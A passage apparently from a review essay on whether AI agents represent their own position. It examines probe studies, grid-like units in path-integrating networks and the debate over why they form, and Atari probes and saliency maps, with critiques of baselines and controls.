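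In the first experiment, the agent had no memory and received the whole map as well as a 9×9 window centred on itself. In the second and third, its only input was a 5×5 or 3×3 window, and the probes read its memory. The researchers left out squares near the edges because a view of the wall would reveal the agent's position, which left 11 columns in the second experiment and 13 in the third. The table gives the range of accuracies across layers or types of probe.

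| Room | Whole map, no memory | 5×5 window, memory | 3×3 window, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | not tested | 26–37% | 55–60% |
| Monsters | not tested | 59–67% | 50–55% |
| Traps | 8–9% | 41–47% | 34–36% |
| Monsters and traps, unlit | 25–35% | 25–30% | 28–30% |
| Uniform chance | 6.7% | 9.1% | 7.7% |

These scores are for columns and rows separately. If a probe predicts the column and the row correctly 60 per cent of the time each, and the errors are independent, it predicts the correct square only 36 per cent of the time.

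In the first column of results, the probes barely beat chance in the room with traps, even though the map that the network receives shows the agent's position. Either the probe failed or the network didn't pass the information on in a usable form. The high scores in that experiment are no more informative, since the network could simply be passing on its input. Immertreu and colleagues recognised this problem, so they moved to small windows.

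With a small window, even a perfect tracker would score below 100 per cent. The agent starts at a random square, and away from the walls one patch of empty floor looks like another, so at first it has no way to know its coordinates. A teleport puts it back in the same situation. The window is also its only input, so it isn't told which move it has just made. Over empty floor, it can count its steps only if its memory already determines which move it will choose. With the 5×5 window, the agent's position was easier to decode in the room with monsters, perhaps because they could serve as landmarks. But the agent in that room was trained separately, and the advantage disappeared with the 3×3 window. Immertreu and colleagues say that comparing agents properly would require testing them all on the same kind of map.

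### What a probe has to beat

Uniform chance is the score of a probe that picks a column at random. It is the right baseline only if the agent spends equal time in every column, and there is no reason to expect that. An agent with a 3×3 window that searches the room efficiently would walk up and down columns 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14, because it can check three columns at once from each. Over a full sweep, it would spend about 18 per cent of its time in each of these columns, not counting steps along the edge of the room. A probe that ignored the activations and always answered "column 5" would therefore score about 18 per cent, more than twice the 7.7 per cent that Immertreu and colleagues count as chance. Nobody knows whether their agents search like this, but always guessing the most common column and row in the recorded steps would have given a better baseline.

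They also report no probe results for an untrained network. That control is particularly important for agents with memory, because a recurrent network with random weights still carries traces of its past inputs. In *CORA*, Penzkofer, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) build a working memory for game agents from recurrent connections that are never trained. In the NetHack rooms, a random network whose window had recently shown a wall might well retain enough for a probe to guess which side of the room it was on.

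A score of 55 to 60 per cent in the empty room would probably survive both corrections. The 8 to 9 per cent in the first experiment would not, and the 25 to 30 per cent in the unlit rooms might or might not.

*Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling* (Yun, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of the missing baselines. Its agent is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It learned without reward, by imitating a million successful runs by a scripted program in BabyAI, a grid world with instructions such as "go to the grey key". In the "blindfolded" version, the network receives the instruction, the starting layout and the actions so far, but not the current layout, so it has to compute the agent's current position by applying the moves to the starting square. In half of the training examples, it also received the layout just before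 success, because the task was otherwise too hard to learn.

| How the agent's square was predicted | One room | Four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the blindfolded network | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Probe on a network that also receives the current layout | 97.8% | 99.7% |
| Probe on untrained networks | 10.2% | 15.8–19.5% |
| Always answering the starting square | 7.4% | 19.1% |

The single room has 36 free squares, so uniform chance is 2.8 per cent. A probe on an untrained network reaches nearly four times that. The choice of baseline hardly matters here because 99.5 per cent is far above all of them, but a probe that reached 10 per cent could have looked like a discovery if compared only with uniform chance.

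The agent's position is also the part of the layout that the blindfolded network tracks best. For the types of objects across the whole single-room board, the probe scored only 64.4 on a measure of precision, compared with 82.2 for assuming that nothing had changed since the start. The instruction helped more than one might expect. When Yun and colleagues trained the network without instructions, accuracy for the agent's square fell to 88.1 per cent. In a separate test with a fixed layout and only actions as input, accuracy was 44.0 per cent, compared with 12.1 per cent for always guessing the starting square.

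This is much better evidence than the NetHack results that a network can keep track of an agent's position through its moves. It doesn't show that reward-based training produces such tracking or, because the probes are small two-layer networks, that the position is linearly decodable. Yun and colleagues also didn't edit the encoded position to see whether the next action would change, so the evidence linking it to behaviour is that the blindfolded network does nearly as well at the task as the one that receives every layout.

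### A language model moving a letter A

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on mazes of 7×7 to 15×15 squares. In the prompt, they told the model that it was controlling an agent and drew the maze in text characters, with an A on the agent's square and a G on the goal. The model then reasoned before answering with one move. The researchers had also tried mazes with hidden areas, which require memory, but dropped them because the models they tested, including GPT-5.1-Thinking, kept backtracking and heading for dead ends they had already found.

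Their probe takes the activations at the end of the prompt, together with the coordinates of a square, and predicts what is in that square: agent, goal, wall or open floor. In 11×11 mazes, a small nonlinear network got up to 75.7 per cent of squares right, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. The nonlinear probe labelled the agent's true square "agent" in 72 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on maze size, though it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. The square it rated most likely to contain the agent was on average less than two steps from the right one, even in the largest mazes. So the model has an approximate representation of the agent's position when it starts to reason. After the reasoning, accuracy over all squares dropped from about 75 to 60 per cent, perhaps because by then the model mainly needs the next move.

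Arghal and colleagues describe the decoded maze as the model's belief and argue that the model acts on it. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one. But if the model acted on the decoded maze, that maze should explain its moves better than the real one does, and it explains them worse. Averaged over maze sizes, 82.5 per cent of moves were optimal in the decoded maze and about 87 per cent in the real one. The researchers attribute this to forcing a blurred position into a single square, and found that more moves were optimal in the decoded maze when they allowed several candidate squares for the agent and the goal. This is a weak test, because every extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal.

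They also tried to change the moves by copying in activations from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying them at all layers always did. Replacing every layer's activations for the maze amounts to giving the model a different maze, so the all-layer result doesn't show that the decoded position guides the choice.

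It is also unclear whether the model represents this position as its own. In the prompt, the model controls an agent that appears in the text as the letter A. The activations might encode A's position in the same way if the prompt asked the model to describe a maze that somebody else was walking through. Running the probe on such prompts would be an easy control.

### Agents with cameras

Visual input makes position easier for an agent to find but harder to interpret. When Wijmans and colleagues applied their floor-plan decoder to an agent with a depth camera, the untrained network's memory scored slightly higher than the trained one's on overlap (42.9 against 40.1 per cent), but the trained memory scored higher on accuracy averaged over free and blocked floor (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). They suspect that an agent that can see where it is going finds simpler solutions than building a map.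 Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) found more in visual agents in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* Their probes recovered how far an agent had progressed from its starting point and which places it could reach, and switching off certain single neurons changed its behaviour dramatically.

More recent work often examines parts of the agent. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) studies agents that receive a photograph taken at the goal. It probes their visual networks for the position of the goal view relative to the current one, counting an answer as right if it is within 2 metres and 20 degrees. This describes the agent's position only in relation to the goal, and it can be worked out from the two pictures.

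Probes for an agent's position can score extremely high when the position is visible in the image. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) re-tests a world model, a network that learns to predict how a scene will change, in a simple two-room arena. A linear probe recovers the agent's position from the network's encoding of single frames with an $r^2$ of 0.9977. A second encoder scores 0.9971, and the difference disappears with a nonlinear probe. The paper criticizes comparing such figures across studies that fitted their probes differently. A more basic limitation is that a single frame can reveal the agent's position only if it is visible there, so the probe tests what the network retains from the image, not whether it tracks anything over time.

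Some robot systems are designed to estimate their own location. *GUIDE* (2026) describes a legged robot that is told its target's location only at the start of a run. Its designers trained part of the network to predict spatial reference vectors from the robot's record of its own movements. *LoGoPlanner* (2025) estimates the robot's position and orientation from its camera images at every step, and uses the estimate to recalculate where the goal is. Finding an encoding of position in these networks would confirm that the training worked, but it wouldn't show that training on navigation alone produces one.

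Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, studied an agent that learned to solve mazes from sparse rewards alone. They found a strong linear relation between its activations and the shape of its paths, and disturbing the most informative directions in the activations made its navigation sharply worse. This links the activations to behaviour but doesn't show that they encode the agent's position, because disturbing whatever a network relies on most usually makes it perform worse.

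### "The agent is at (3, 7)" and "I am at (3, 7)"

Immertreu and colleagues use the same probe results as evidence for both a world model and a self model. In their method diagram, they take successful decoding of the agent's position to show that it "developed a world model". They leave distinguishing the two models to future work, for which they suggest giving agents internal variables such as hit points and making changes in these variables part of the reward. They also propose editing the activations that encode position to see whether the agent's path changes. They mention that the agent always appears in the middle of its window, as the one stable element in a changing scene.

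That last detail undermines the self-model reading more than they acknowledge. Put the corner of the room at (0, 0) and the agent at $p = (3, 7)$, meaning three columns to the right and seven rows down. In a window centred on the agent, the corner lies at

$$r = (0, 0) - p = (-3, -7)$$

Suppose a linear probe recovers the agent's position from activations $z$ as $\hat{p} = Wz + b$. Then

$$\hat{r} = -Wz - b$$

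recovers the position of the corner relative to the agent, with errors of exactly the same size. Nothing in the score can favour "the agent is at (3, 7)" over "the corner is three columns left and seven rows up". Like the ant's distance and bearing to its nest, the second description contains nothing that stands for the agent.

Environments commonly present the world relative to the agent. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) includes mazes in which the agent receives the full map, but the map shifts so that the agent is always at its centre. An agent could solve such a maze by moving whatever leads to the goal closer to the centre. Penzkofer and colleagues' agent stores the objects it has observed by their places in its field of view, and the researchers can decode this memory into a picture. The researchers themselves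 added an arrowhead to mark the agent, to make the picture easier to follow. A linear probe on the same memory identified which object the agent was looking for with 98.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.6 per cent for always giving the more common answer, so the memory held the information the task required.

The blindfolded BabyAI network and the language model, by contrast, receive a map with a fixed frame, on which the agent is one object among several, so the probes do decode something of the form "the agent is at (3, 7)". But the input marks which object is the agent, so neither network has to work out which one its actions move. To look for evidence of "I am at (3, 7)", an experimenter could put several identical figures on the map, switch the network's control from one to another partway through, and check whether the encoded position changes to that of the newly controlled figure.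 Games in which players must first work out which figure they control have this structure, but researchers have used them mainly to test behaviour.

The NetHack recordings may already allow a more modest test. A teleport displaces the agent much as an experimenter displaces an ant by picking it up. An agent that only adds up its moves would still encode a position based on the old square, whereas one that also corrects itself from what it observes would switch to the new position soon after a wall came into its window. Immertreu and colleagues report only averages over all steps, which don't separate these two cases. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses another suitable set-up, in which a maze agent with a 3×3 window returns to the start after each attempt while its memory carries over. A probe trained on ordinary steps and applied just after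 the return would show how quickly the encoded position comes to match the agent's actual position. Such an update would meet one of Hauser's requirements for self-representation, that the system updates the representation from its senses. With a centred window, though, it would still leave open whether anything in the network stands for the agent.

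## Single-unit recordings: grid-like codes in navigation networks

A probe combines many activations, so its success reveals little about what any one of them does. Neuroscientists who study navigation often record a single cell instead, while an animal moves around a room, and then look at where the animal was when the cell was active. Researchers who did the same with artificial networks found units that resemble the brain's grid cells, and have disagreed since about what causes those units to form.

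### Grid cells in mammals

A grid cell is a neuron in the medial entorhinal cortex, a brain region that feeds into the hippocampus. It fires when the animal is at any of a set of places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles, so each place has six neighbours arranged in a hexagon. Researchers first described grid cells in rats in 2005. Place cells, which are in the hippocampus, each fire at one or a few places with no regular pattern.

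A single grid cell fires in many places, so its activity alone is a poor guide to the animal's location. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, explain why a population of grid cells is a much better guide. Grid cells are grouped into modules. The cells in a module share the same lattice of firing locations, but each cell's copy is shifted by a different amount. A rodent has a handful of modules with different lattice spacings, and the combination of active cells across modules identifies the place.

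A one-dimensional example is a corridor 15 metres long, with one module that repeats every 3 metres and another that repeats every 5. An animal 7 metres along is 1 metre into the first module's cycle and 2 metres into the second's, and no other point in the corridor has the code (1, 2). If the animal walks a metre forward, both numbers go up by 1, returning to 0 at the end of a cycle. This rule is the same everywhere, which makes path integration easy. The route to a goal can be found by subtracting the animal's code from the goal's. A goal at 11 metres has the code (2, 1), so the difference is (1, −1), which is equivalent to (1, 4) because the second cycle is 5 metres long. The only move that fits (1, 4) and stays inside the corridor is 4 metres forward.

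Damage to the medial entorhinal cortex impairs path integration in animals. Dorrell and Whittington give most weight to an experiment that removed one type of receptor from this region. The removal disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals got worse at path integration.

### Scoring a unit for gridness

To look for grid cells in a network, researchers need to measure how hexagonal a unit's activity is. *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) uses a measure from neuroscience.

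1. Divide the floor into 32×32 squares and average the unit's activity over all the moments the agent spent in each square. This gives a map of where the unit is active.
2. Slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two match at each shift. A hexagonal pattern gives a peak in the centre, where there is no shift, and six peaks around it.
3. Cut out a ring that leaves out the central peak, rotate it in steps of 30 degrees, and correlate each rotated ring with the original.
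4. Compare the rotations that should match with those that should not:

$$\text{gridness} = \min(r_{60}, r_{120}) - \max(r_{30}, r_{90}, r_{150})$$

Here $r_{60}$ is the correlation after a turn of 60 degrees, and so on. A hexagonal pattern looks the same after a turn of 60 degrees, but after 30 degrees its peaks fall into the gaps. A square lattice matches itself at 90 degrees, so it scores badly. The unit's score is the highest result across rings of several sizes.

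Even a random map can score above zero, so Banino and colleagues set a threshold by moving each unit's patches of activity to random places, 100 times per unit. Only 5 per cent of these shuffled maps scored above 0.37. Units from 500 untrained networks gave a lower threshold, so they used the stricter 0.37.

### A network trained to report its position

Banino and colleagues simulated a rat running around a square arena 2.2 metres wide for 15 seconds at a time. At each step, their network received the rat's speed and rate of turning. A recurrent layer of 128 units processed this input and passed the result to a layer of 512 units, which fed 256 simulated place cells and 12 simulated head-direction cells.

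No reward was involved at this stage. Training compared the network's outputs at every step with the right answers, which the researchers calculated from the rat's true position $x$ and heading. For a place cell with its centre at $\mu_i$, the right answer was

$$c_i = \frac{e^{-\lVert x-\mu_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

which is high when the rat is closer to that centre than to the others. The rat's own position was therefore the training target, and the network also received the true starting position. That its activations encode position is no surprise. The interesting result is the form the encoding took.

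After 15 seconds, the trained network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, against 91 cm for an untrained network. Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2 per cent) passed the gridness threshold, which was set so that about 26 would pass if the units were no more grid-like than shuffled maps. Another 10.2 per cent responded to heading and 8.7 per cent to the edges of the arena. The spacings of the grid-like units clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, much like grid-cell modules in rodents. When the researchers retrained the network 100 times, an average of 23 per cent of units were grid-like.

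Grid-like units appeared only when the network was trained with dropout or a similar constraint. Dropout silences a random selection of units at each training step, here half of the 512, so that the network can't rely on just a few of them. The 512 units have no connections to one another. They sit between the recurrent layer, which tracks position, and the output.

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, got related results from a much simpler network of 100 recurrent units. It received speed and direction as inputs and was again trained to output position, this time directly as $x$ and $y$ coordinates, with a penalty for high activity. Some units developed regular lattices, while others were active in bands or along walls. But the lattices followed the shape of the arena. They were rectangular in a square arena, where animals'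 grid cells usually remain triangular, and had fewer repeats than in animals.

### An agent that uses the grid code

Banino and colleagues then built their grid network into an agent that learns from reward. The agent sees its surroundings in first person and has to find a goal as many times as possible in 90 seconds. Each time it reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and is moved to a random place. A second recurrent network, the policy network, chooses the actions and estimates expected future reward. Its inputs include the current activity of the grid network's middle layer and a stored copy of that activity from the agent's last arrival at the goal.

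Reward trained only the policy network and its visual input. The grid network and the vision module that gave it occasional position estimates continued to learn from true positions and headings, and no training signal passed between them and the policy network. The experiment therefore shows that an agent trained by reward can make good use of a position code, but not that reward produces one.

The agent did make very good use of it. The table gives average scores per episode.

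| Player | Open arena | Rooms | Rooms with changing doors | Shortcut maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with grid network | 289 | 346.5 | 284.3 | 124.1 |
| Agent with place-cell input | 238 | 258.8 | 90.5 | 60.9 |
| Standard agent with neither | – | 137.0 | 48.7 | 59.7 |
| Professional human player | – | 261 | 240.5 | – |

The human had only ten practice episodes in each environment, so that comparison is rough. The second row is more informative because the simulator gave this agent place-cell activity calculated from its true position. The agent therefore had more accurate information than the one with the grid network, but it still did worse. The format of the position code evidently affects the policy network's performance.

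In the shortcut maze, five corridors led towards the goal, but only the one at the far end was open until the agent first reached the goal, when all five opened. The agent with the grid network then mostly switched to the most direct corridors, while the others did not reliably do so. In another maze, the shortest corridors were closed at both ends throughout training, so no agent had ever been inside them. When they opened, the agent with the grid network went through them, while the others kept to the longer routes they knew.

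In the first of two interventions testing how the policy network uses the code, the researchers replaced the stored goal code with the grid network's activity from a random place the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although there was nothing there. This is strong evidence that the policy network steers the agent towards the location the code represents.

In the second, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the stored goal code, using an agent trained to cope with some missing units. They report an average score of 126.1 when they silenced the most grid-like units, 152.5 for a random quarter, and 151.7 for the same number of units that had several patches of activity but no grid. The difference is modest, and they suggest that the training with missing units reduced it. They left the code for the agent's current position intact, so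 the experiment is about how the agent remembers its destination and can't show that grid-like units are needed for the agent to know where it is.

### Do networks that track position form grids?

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate". *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, 2022) tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. The networks varied in architecture, training algorithm, activation function and, most importantly, the form in which they had to output their position. A network counted as tracking position if its error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a gridness above 0.8.

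Most of the networks learned to track position, but few had even one grid-like unit. Networks trained to report plain coordinates, or place cells with bell-shaped fields, did not form grids. Grids appeared only when each target place cell had a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression (a "Mexican hat"), and only for some versions of that shape. The sweep concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, so if anything it favoured finding them.

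The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Any pattern of activity across a floor is a sum of waves. Let $\tilde p(k)$ be the strength, in one target place cell's pattern, of the wave that repeats every $2\pi/k$ metres. For a simple bump of width $\sigma$,

$$\tilde p(k) \propto e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$$

This is largest at $k = 0$, which is a flat map with no repetition. A Mexican hat is a narrow bump minus a wider one:

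$$\tilde p(k) = a\,e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - b\,e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

With suitable heights and widths, the second term cancels the longest waves, and the strength peaks at some $k^*$ above zero. Units reproduce such targets best with patterns that repeat at the corresponding wavelength, and three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice. The target therefore determines the grid spacing. In the sweep, wider hats produced grids with wider spacing, and almost every network had a single spacing, whereas animals have several.

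Real place cells also vary more than these targets. When Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete gave the target cells fields of different sizes, with several fields per cell, the networks tracked position just as accurately but formed no grids.

### The reply, and tests of the theory behind it

Much of this mathematics came from the other side of the dispute. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) state that hexagonal grids require both Mexican-hat targets and units whose activity can't be negative. They trained three very different networks. Broad bump targets produced square lattices in all three, Mexican-hat targets produced irregular patterns, and Mexican-hat targets combined with non-negative activity produced regular hexagons. They argue that this explains why grids are so common in networks that track position.

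One of the three, however, formed hexagonal grids without doing path integration. It received place-cell activity directly and had no information about movement. Sorscher and colleagues also report that networks without the restriction to non-negative activity tracked position accurately, though their units were much less grid-like. These results are consistent with the sweep's finding that a network can have either grid-like units or path integration without the other.

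They also found that the units Banino and colleagues had called grid-like scored no higher than smoothed maps of random noise. A smoothed random map has blobs of similar size at roughly similar distances, so it is a stricter comparison than shuffled patches. If it is the right comparison, the figure of 25 per cent means very little. This criticism doesn't affect the shortcut results or the fake-goal experiment, since neither requires the code to be hexagonal.

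Sorscher and several co-authors also replied directly to the sweep. They took it as a charge of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the unified theory already covered the results, according to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. They also said that simple bumps should produce lattices with the right settings, and provided code that produced square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network with 50 per cent dropout, and that the lattices disappeared when they lowered the dropout or the learning rate, or switched to another training algorithm. The network tracked position well without these settings.

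They also tested the theory's predictions about when grids form. Inside the range of Mexican hats where the theory predicts grids, most networks didn't develop them. In the original sweep, only one of 1,086 runs with adjustable hats beat the networks trained on the favoured target, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starting points did poorly. The theory also predicts that non-negative activity favours hexagons over squares, but in these tests it increased squares more than hexagons, though it increased both.

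The unified theory assumes that individual place cells have a Mexican-hat profile and that place cells as a population represent every part of the room in the same way. *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) compared both assumptions with recordings from animals and concluded that neither is likely to be true.

Dorrell and Whittington, who have their own theory of grid cells, take a position between the two camps. They don't think the need for precise settings is a fatal problem, because the brain could use those settings. They are more worried about the unrealistic place cells. They also find that networks that only encode position efficiently can form hexagons, but the hexagons point in different directions. Adding path integration lines them up, as in a real module. They conclude that a network will robustly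 learn grids if it has to track position, encode it well and obey biological limits such as low, non-negative activity, though exactly which limits it needs is still unclear.

In a report on *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* for the journal *eLife*, a referee objects that researchers tend to confuse two purposes of such models: finding out what grid cells are for, given realistic constraints, and finding out which constraints produce them, given a known purpose. Neither purpose matters much for artificial agents, where the useful result is that accurate position tracking doesn't require a hexagonal code. Both camps' experiments support this.

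### Which units do the tracking

Even in a network with grid-like units, other units may be the ones that track the agent's position. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained a version of Sorscher's network with 4,096 units on three environments, each with its own arrangement of place cells. Some units became grid-like. They then looked for groups of units whose joint activity kept the same structure in every environment, and found 604 units that were mostly active in parallel bands across the floor.

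Together, the activity of these units forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Units with bands in one direction encode the agent's position within a repeating cycle along that direction, which can be drawn as a circle. Units with bands in another direction add a second circle, and two independent circles make a torus. Only 56 of these 604 units were also among the 604 with the highest gridness, fewer than the 89 or so expected by chance.

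Schøyen and colleagues then silenced units and measured how well the network tracked position. Silencing the most grid-like units impaired tracking about as much as silencing random ones. Silencing the band-like units impaired it far more, and with 200 of them silenced the network could hardly track position at all. Silencing two other groups of units also had a significant effect, so the band-like units may not be solely responsible for tracking. Still, this is a more direct test than silencing part of a goal code, because it measures position tracking itself.

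Dorrell and Whittington describe a likely explanation from other researchers, in which the network splits movement across a floor into two one-dimensional problems and solves each with a set of band-like units. It then combines the bands into a hexagonal grid because the training target rewards one. On this account, the grid is part of how the network outputs its position. Animal experiments suggest that brains work differently, but Sorscher and colleagues consider the direct evidence in animals thin because it is hard to interfere with grid cells alone.

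*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why the torus might matter more than the hexagons. Walking a metre north and then a metre east leads to the same place as walking east first, so a position code must represent both endpoints identically. The paper shows that if the code must also keep activity within limits and have no edges, its states must form a torus. This argument doesn't determine what single units look like. In a small network built to contain a torus, units were hexagonal only when the torus was of intermediate size. Smaller tori gave diffuse patterns, and larger ones gave squares.

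*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* (2025) goes further, with a model that performs path integration without grid cells. The paper leaves open the possibility that grid cells serve other purposes, such as measuring distance or supporting memory.

Most of these networks were trained with the correct position as the target. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) instead trains a recurrent network to predict what it will sense next from distorted versions of what it has just sensed and from signals about its own movement. Grid-like and place-like units both appear in this network, provided that each unit can only excite or only inhibit others, as real neurons generally do. This suggests that a network can develop a code for its position because position helps it predict its observations, even if no one trains it to report where it is.

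### A coordinate system for position

A grid code gives positions relative to the room, unlike a window centred on the agent. The agent built by Banino and colleagues also uses vision to correct its estimate of its position, which the displaced desert ant does not do. Each time the agent reached the goal, it was moved to a random spot, and its grid network learned to work out the new position with the help of the vision module.

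But coordinates apply to anything that has a location. That agent's policy network receives two sets of coordinates in the same format, one for where the agent is and one for where the goal was. Nothing in the first set marks it as the agent's own. The two differ only in which input they arrive through, and the engineers fixed that in advance, much as AlphaZero's designers fixed which channels hold its own pieces. The fake-goal experiment worked because a record of where the agent had once been could also serve as a destination. A matching experiment would put a false position into the other input and check whether the agent sets off in the direction that would be right from there. If it did, that would show that the policy network uses this input as the agent's location, though the engineers would still have chosen the input.

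A coordinate system also has an origin, and in animals the origin can apparently change. *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation*, an animal study from 2025, reports that grid cells track movement even while they switch between frames of reference. After such a switch, a map of a cell's activity drawn in room coordinates could lose its regular pattern even though the cell still tracks the animal's movements. The same could happen with an artificial unit, so failing to find grid-like units in an agent is weak evidence that it doesn't track its position. A probe for position is the better test.

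## Decoders and saliency maps in Atari, StarCraft, Dota 2 and team games

A position probe needs the true position as its label, which for Atari games can be read from the console's memory. The Atari 2600 has only 128 bytes of working memory, which hold the state of the game. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used annotated copies of the code for 22 games to find which bytes store the player's coordinates, the score, the number of lives and other variables. This gave them labels for every frame.

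### What Atari networks encode about the player's figure

For each fact, Anand and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict which of the 256 possible values a byte held. They scored the probes by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a probe finds most cases of a value and is usually right when it predicts that value. Most of the networks they probed were encoders rather than agents. These encoders turn a single frame into 256 numbers and were trained on images, without reward. The table gives average scores on frames from random play.

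| What the probe reads | Player's coordinates | Score, clock, lives and other displays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always the most common value) | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| An untrained network | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| The best encoder trained without labels | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| A network trained on the labels themselves | 0.81 | 0.91 |

The untrained network gets more than half of the best encoder's score for the player's coordinates, and two thirds of it for the displays.

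In Boxing, the best encoder scored 0.56 and 0.37 for the two coordinates of the player's figure, and 0.51 and 0.38 for the opponent's. It apparently encoded the two boxers about equally well, and nothing in its training on images favored either one.

In an appendix, Anand and colleagues probed agents that had learned the games from reward over 50 million time steps. The probes averaged 0.27 across all facts and games, compared with 0.38 for an untrained network on the same frames. Probe scores were lower for the trained agent in 20 of the 22 games, including some that it played extremely well. In Pong, where the agent averaged the maximum of 21 points, the probes scored 0.09, against 0.10 for the untrained network and 0.87 for a network trained on the labels. The frames clearly contained the information, but the probes could not recover it from the agent's activations.

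This is less strange than it sounds. A single linear layer separates the probed activations from the agent's action probabilities, and another separates them from its value output, so training has little reason to preserve anything that these two outputs don't need. To play Pong, an agent mostly needs to know how far its paddle is above or below the ball:

$$d = y_{\text{ball}} - y_{\text{paddle}}$$

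If the activations keep $d$ and discard the two heights, a probe for the paddle's height will fail even though the agent uses its position at every step. The scoring also gives a probe that is one pixel off no more credit than one that is fifty pixels off. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they don't report the agents' scores for the player's coordinates separately. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent encodes its coordinates because it plays well, or that it ignores its position because a probe failed.

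### Finding the part of the screen that the agent controls

An encoder trained only on images of Boxing can't learn which boxer the agent controls. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018) built a model that can identify what the agent controls. It receives two consecutive frames and predicts which action the agent took between them. In Freeway, the agent steers a chicken across a road full of cars. The agent's actions don't affect the cars, so the model can predict the action only by attending to the chicken.

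The model divides the screen into a grid of 9×9 cells. From each cell $(i,j)$ it computes a list of scores $e(i,j)$, one for each possible action, based on what the cell looks like and how it has changed. It also gives each cell a weight $\alpha(i,j)$, and the weights add up to 1. Its prediction is

$$p(\text{action}) = \text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,e(i,j)\Big)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training the model to predict the actual action shifts weight towards the cells that reveal it, and the cell with the largest weight serves as an estimate of the player's location. Nobody has to label the location. In the four games where Choi and colleagues checked the estimate against the console's memory, it was typically one or two cells off. The error grew when the agent entered a new room and then shrank as the model adapted.

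The researchers used the estimate to encourage exploration, giving the agent a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ counts its visits to the same combination of location, type of room and reward collected so far. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the agent's score rose from 13 to 6,635. Using the true coordinates instead gave 6,600, so the rough estimate was good enough there. In Private Eye, however, the agent scored only 5,316 with the estimate, compared with 24,296 with the true coordinates.

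Choi and colleagues call this self-localization and connect it with self-awareness. The model does identify the agent in a sense, since it works out which thing on the screen responds to the agent's actions. But it is a separate network, and its output reaches the agent only through the bonus. The experiment doesn't show that the network choosing the actions contains anything similar.

The model's design also suggests that it would fail a stricter test, in which the buttons suddenly start to move a different figure. It computes the weights only from how each cell looks in the current frame. During training, it uses movement to learn what the controllable figure looks like, but afterwards it finds the figure by its appearance. The largest weight would presumably stay on the old figure until further training corrected it.

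### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small patch of the frame at a time. If $I$ is the original frame and $I'$ the frame with one patch blurred, the patch has two saliency scores:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac12\lVert \pi(I)-\pi(I')\rVert^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac12\big(V(I)-V(I')\big)^2$$

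Here $\pi(I)$ is the list of scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities, and $V(I)$ is the value. Repeating this across the frame gives one map for the policy and another for the value. The two can differ because part of the screen may matter for the agent's prospects without affecting its next move.

In Pong, the saliency maps highlighted the ball and the paddles while the point was undecided. Once the agent had hit a shot its opponent could not return, saliency concentrated on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues found this sensible because neither paddle could still change the result. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, they linked high saliency around a gap in the wall to the strategy of sending the ball through it.

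A bright patch over the agent's own paddle shows that the pixels there affect the output. It doesn't show what the network computes from them, or that the network distinguishes its own paddle from other objects whose position matters, such as the ball, which can be just as bright. Blurring can also produce images unlike any in training, and a network may react to their unfamiliarity as well as to the lost information.

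Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested whether saliency maps support the explanations people base on them. They used versions of Atari games in which they could change one element and leave the rest alone. If an agent understands that a gap in the Breakout wall is useful, high saliency should follow the gap when the experimenters move it sideways, but it did not do so consistently.

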